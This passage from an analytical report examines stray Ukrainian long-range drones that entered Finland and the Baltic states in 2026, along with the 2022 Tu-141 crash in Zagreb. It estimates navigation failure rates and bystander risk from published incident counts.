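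The most damaging incident happened on 7 May in Rēzekne, a Latvian town 40 kilometres from the Russian border. Two drones hit a fuel depot and damaged four storage tanks, according to Höller's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026). The tanks were empty, which probably prevented a much larger fire, and nobody was injured. European Pravda's *How the Ukrainian drone incident brought down Latvia's government* (2026) reports that three drones entered Latvia in all. Ukraine acknowledged that the drones were its own and apologised.

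Latvia's defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned three days later, after the prime minister, Evika Siliņa, said he had lost her trust and the public's. His removal triggered the collapse of the three-party coalition, according to PISM's *Attempts to form a new government in Latvia*. Siliņa resigned on 14 May (Hallam, 2026, *Latvia's PM resigns in fallout over stray Ukrainian drones*). Neither politician had any part in designing or launching the drones, and a calculation of deaths per flight hour would not include the loss of their jobs.

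NATO aircraft then began shooting down stray drones. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) reports that a Romanian jet destroyed one over Estonia on 19 May, the first time a NATO fighter had done so there, and that Lithuania told people in Vilnius to take shelter the next day. An Italian jet shot down another over Latvia on 14 August, according to Lrytas' *Latvija* (2026).

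Shooting at a stray drone creates its own risk. After the March crash in Latvia, a Latvian officer quoted in Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Drone Crashes in Latvia, Others Detected Near Estonia* warned that "anything brought down in the air will fall somewhere on the ground". On 11 November at least four drones entered Baltic airspace, and one of the alerts covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026). NATO forces tried to shoot one down over northern Lithuania. People later found missile debris on the ground, and officials couldn't say at first whether the missile had hit the drone, according to Reuters' *Baltic Nations, Finland Issue Drone Warnings Amid Russia-Ukraine Strikes* (2026).

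In the latest incidents, on 27 November, a drone briefly crossed into Latvia, while Estonia sounded an alert across six south-eastern counties (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*). Neither officials nor the press reported any deaths or injuries from the stray drones in Finland and the Baltic states between March and the end of November.

### What sent them off course

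Herem listed three possible causes: human or technical errors in setting the routes, electronic interference and damage from Russian air defences. Each would need a different remedy. A second person checking the route before launch could catch a planning error, and backup navigation could help against jamming, but neither would do much for a drone with a damaged wing.

Finland's investigation provides the best evidence of interference, because the police and border guards had wreckage to examine. They concluded that all four drones had been pushed off course by the weather and strong jamming of satellite navigation signals in the eastern Gulf of Finland (Lehto, 2026, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*). The wind was blowing almost from the south.

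Wind alone is unlikely to explain the distance of about 160 kilometres between Ust-Luga and Kouvola. A southerly wind of 10 metres per second would take more than four hours to carry a drone that far, whereas a drone that missed the port and flew on at 150 kilometres per hour would take little more than an hour. If Ust-Luga was the target, which is not stated in the published findings, the drones probably covered most of the distance by flying on after they should have arrived. A timer set to end a six-hour flight 18 minutes after the planned arrival would have limited the overshoot to 45 kilometres.

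Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, went further than the Finns and said that Russian electronic warfare was "deliberately diverting" the drones. Höller treats this as the strongest public confirmation so far that Russia uses the tactic. Sybiha's claim deserves some caution, because blaming Russia also spares Ukraine awkward questions about its route planning. Jamming can send a drone into a neighbouring country without anyone intending it to go there. Deliberate diversion would require feeding the drone a false position, and no published flight data show that this happened.

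In ERR News' *EDF commander*, the head of the Estonian defence forces attributed the March strays to Russian air defences as well as GPS interference. Estonian World's *Estonia on drone alert after airspace breach* reports that on another night, some of the drones over Estonia flew in straight lines and others did not, which officials took as a sign of Russian countermeasures. These flight paths are weak evidence either way, because a drone with a wrongly programmed route flies straight, but so can one that a steady false signal has shifted sideways.

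On 11 November, one of the drones entered Estonia near Krabi after crossing Lithuania and Latvia, and Herem said nobody had a confirmed explanation for it. Pro-war Russian channels claimed that the Baltic states secretly let Ukraine use their airspace. Latvia rejected this, and Meduza found no independent confirmation. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not planned routes through Estonian airspace, and Herem saw no reason to doubt this from the surviving drone parts.

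### What failure rates the counts allow

Herem's "thousands" is too vague for a single rate, but it allows a range:

| Drones flown near Estonia (assumed) | Rate of entering Estonian airspace | Rate of falling in Estonia |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 51 | 1 in 333 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 128 | 1 in 833 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 1,667 |

If 5,000 drones each flew for six hours, one entered Estonia for every 770 flight hours. That is about 130 times the rate at which the corridor drone is allowed to stray undetected. The comparison is rough because nobody built these drones to meet that target, but it suggests how far wartime practice can be from a civil safety case.

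The share of drones that stray into another country depends heavily on which drones are counted. Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* that on the night of 1 September the Estonian Air Force detected around a dozen drones near the border and one entered the country, a rate of about one in 12. Russian air defences reportedly intercepted 38 more in the neighbouring Leningrad region. If that figure is right, at least 39 drones took part and the rate was no higher than one in 39. Even this lower rate is a poor guide to other nights, because raids with no strays attract less attention.

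The 39 entries also happened on only 12 days. If jamming affects a whole raid at once, they are closer to 12 independent events than to 39. The plausible range for the long-run average over such a period is 28 to 53 if there were 39 independent events, but 6 to 21 if there were 12, which is much wider in proportion to the count.

All these rates are lower bounds on how often the drones left their routes. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, so a drone could cross a corner of the country and leave without anyone noticing. Even drones that fell sometimes escaped notice:

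- On 3 June the Estonian military reported no drones in the country's airspace. A week later, a man mowing grass in Rõuge found one with about 5 kilograms of explosives. Security officials then matched it to a radar contact from 3 June, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone carrying about five kilograms of explosives found in Estonia* (2026). It is probably the sixth fall in Herem's count, since his published list describes only five.
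- On 24 August somebody found wreckage near Aakre in Estonia, and the authorities still don't know when the drone arrived.
- In October the Latvian military spent two days looking for the source of an explosion-like sound and gave up. The wreckage of a foreign drone turned up nearby on the 24th, six days after the sound, as Daily Baltic's *Authorities find foreign drone wreckage in Alūksne forest* (2026) reports.

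The count also omits drones that strayed elsewhere, such as any that ended up 25 kilometres off course over Russia or reached only Latvia, Lithuania or Finland. Russian air defences also shot down many drones before they could stray. If half of 5,000 drones never got near Estonia, the rate among the rest was one in 64 rather than one in 128.

The figures don't give even a minimum number of navigation failures, because some of the 39 may have followed a wrongly programmed route perfectly or flown on with battle damage. An assessor can use the count to estimate the danger to Estonians, but not to judge a particular navigation system.

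The absence of casualties is also weaker evidence than it seems. Estonia has about 30 people per square kilometre. Suppose a falling armed drone endangers everyone within 18 metres, an area of about 1,000 square metres. Six falls at random places would then endanger about 0.2 people on average, so the chance of hurting nobody would be above 80 per cent. In the example town, with 5,000 people per square kilometre, a single fall would endanger about five people on average.

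The risk could also grow without any change in the drones, because twice as many flights at the same stray rate would produce twice as many strays. KAS, a German political foundation, expects Ukrainian strikes on Russia to keep increasing. Finland's military intelligence chief said the danger rises with each attack near the Gulf of Finland, according to Daily Sabah's *Finland warns of rising risk of drones drifting from Ukraine war*.

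### The Tu-141 that reached Zagreb

Four years earlier, on the night of 10 March 2022, a much heavier stray drone, a Tu-141, flew out of Ukraine and crashed in Zagreb, the Croatian capital. The Tu-141 is a Soviet jet drone of about six tonnes, designed in the 1970s to fly a programmed route and take photographs. It spent about three minutes over Romania, 40 over Hungary and seven over Croatia, then apparently ran out of fuel. It came down near student residences and damaged about 40 parked cars, but hurt nobody.

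Croatian officials said the drone had carried a bomb. Ukraine and Russia both denied launching it, and no public account explains why it flew west. Its design predates satellite navigation, so GPS jamming is an unlikely explanation. A wrongly entered route or a failed guidance system would fit better.

The Tu-141 flew about 580 kilometres beyond the Ukrainian border at roughly 700 kilometres per hour, so each extra minute took it about 12 kilometres further. Air defence radars tracked it, but nobody shot it down. As with the drones that reached Finland, nothing on board ended the flight once it had gone wrong. A simple limit on flight time or fuel could have brought it down much sooner, although it might then have hit someone in Hungary.

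The Tu-141's crash rate can't be calculated because the number of flights Ukraine made with it isn't public. The crash is more useful as a warning about relying on the 2026 record. A six-tonne aircraft came down among student residences and injured no one by luck, which a safety case shouldn't assume will happen again.

### Evidence from the field in Ukraine

Most published figures on Ukraine's drones do not measure whether autonomous navigation works, although Ukraine has used more drones under jamming than any other country and should provide the best evidence. For example, in a 2025 study for the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous guidance had raised the share of small attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The study drew on interviews rather than a controlled trial.

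They also mainly concern the last stretch of a flight, when a drone keeps heading for something that a pilot has already picked out on a screen. A drone can do that without knowing its position on a map, so the success rate gives little support to a claim about a 50-kilometre flight without satellite navigation.

In an independent estimate from early 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, wrote that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the place and the pilot. The 20 to 40 per cent that got through is about twice the starting rate in the CSIS study. If both studies describe similar drones, the improvement from autonomy could be twofold rather than fivefold.

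Makers' announcements are even weaker evidence. Auterion, a drone software company, said in 2025 that it would send 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine, which shows demand but not how the kits perform under jamming. In November 2025, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, because the aircraft crashed and missed their targets. An assessor can't calculate a failure rate in either case without a full list of flights.

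The attacks on Ust-Luga provide some independent evidence about long flights. Fires at the port show that some drones reached it despite heavy jamming. But finding a port several kilometres across takes less accuracy than staying within a corridor 100 metres wide, and the public reports don't describe how the successful drones navigated. Some may have used cameras and maps, and others a satellite receiver that resisted the jamming.

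Better guidance could still reduce the danger to bystanders by cutting the number of launches. To hit 100 targets at a success rate of 15 per cent, a force has to launch about 667 drones, of which 567 miss. At 75 per cent, it launches about 133, of which 33 miss. That doesn't necessarily make the operation 17 times safer, because a small piloted drone usually comes down soon after it loses its link, while an autonomous one can fly on until its battery is empty. An assessor would need to know where the drones that miss come down, and none of these sources records that.
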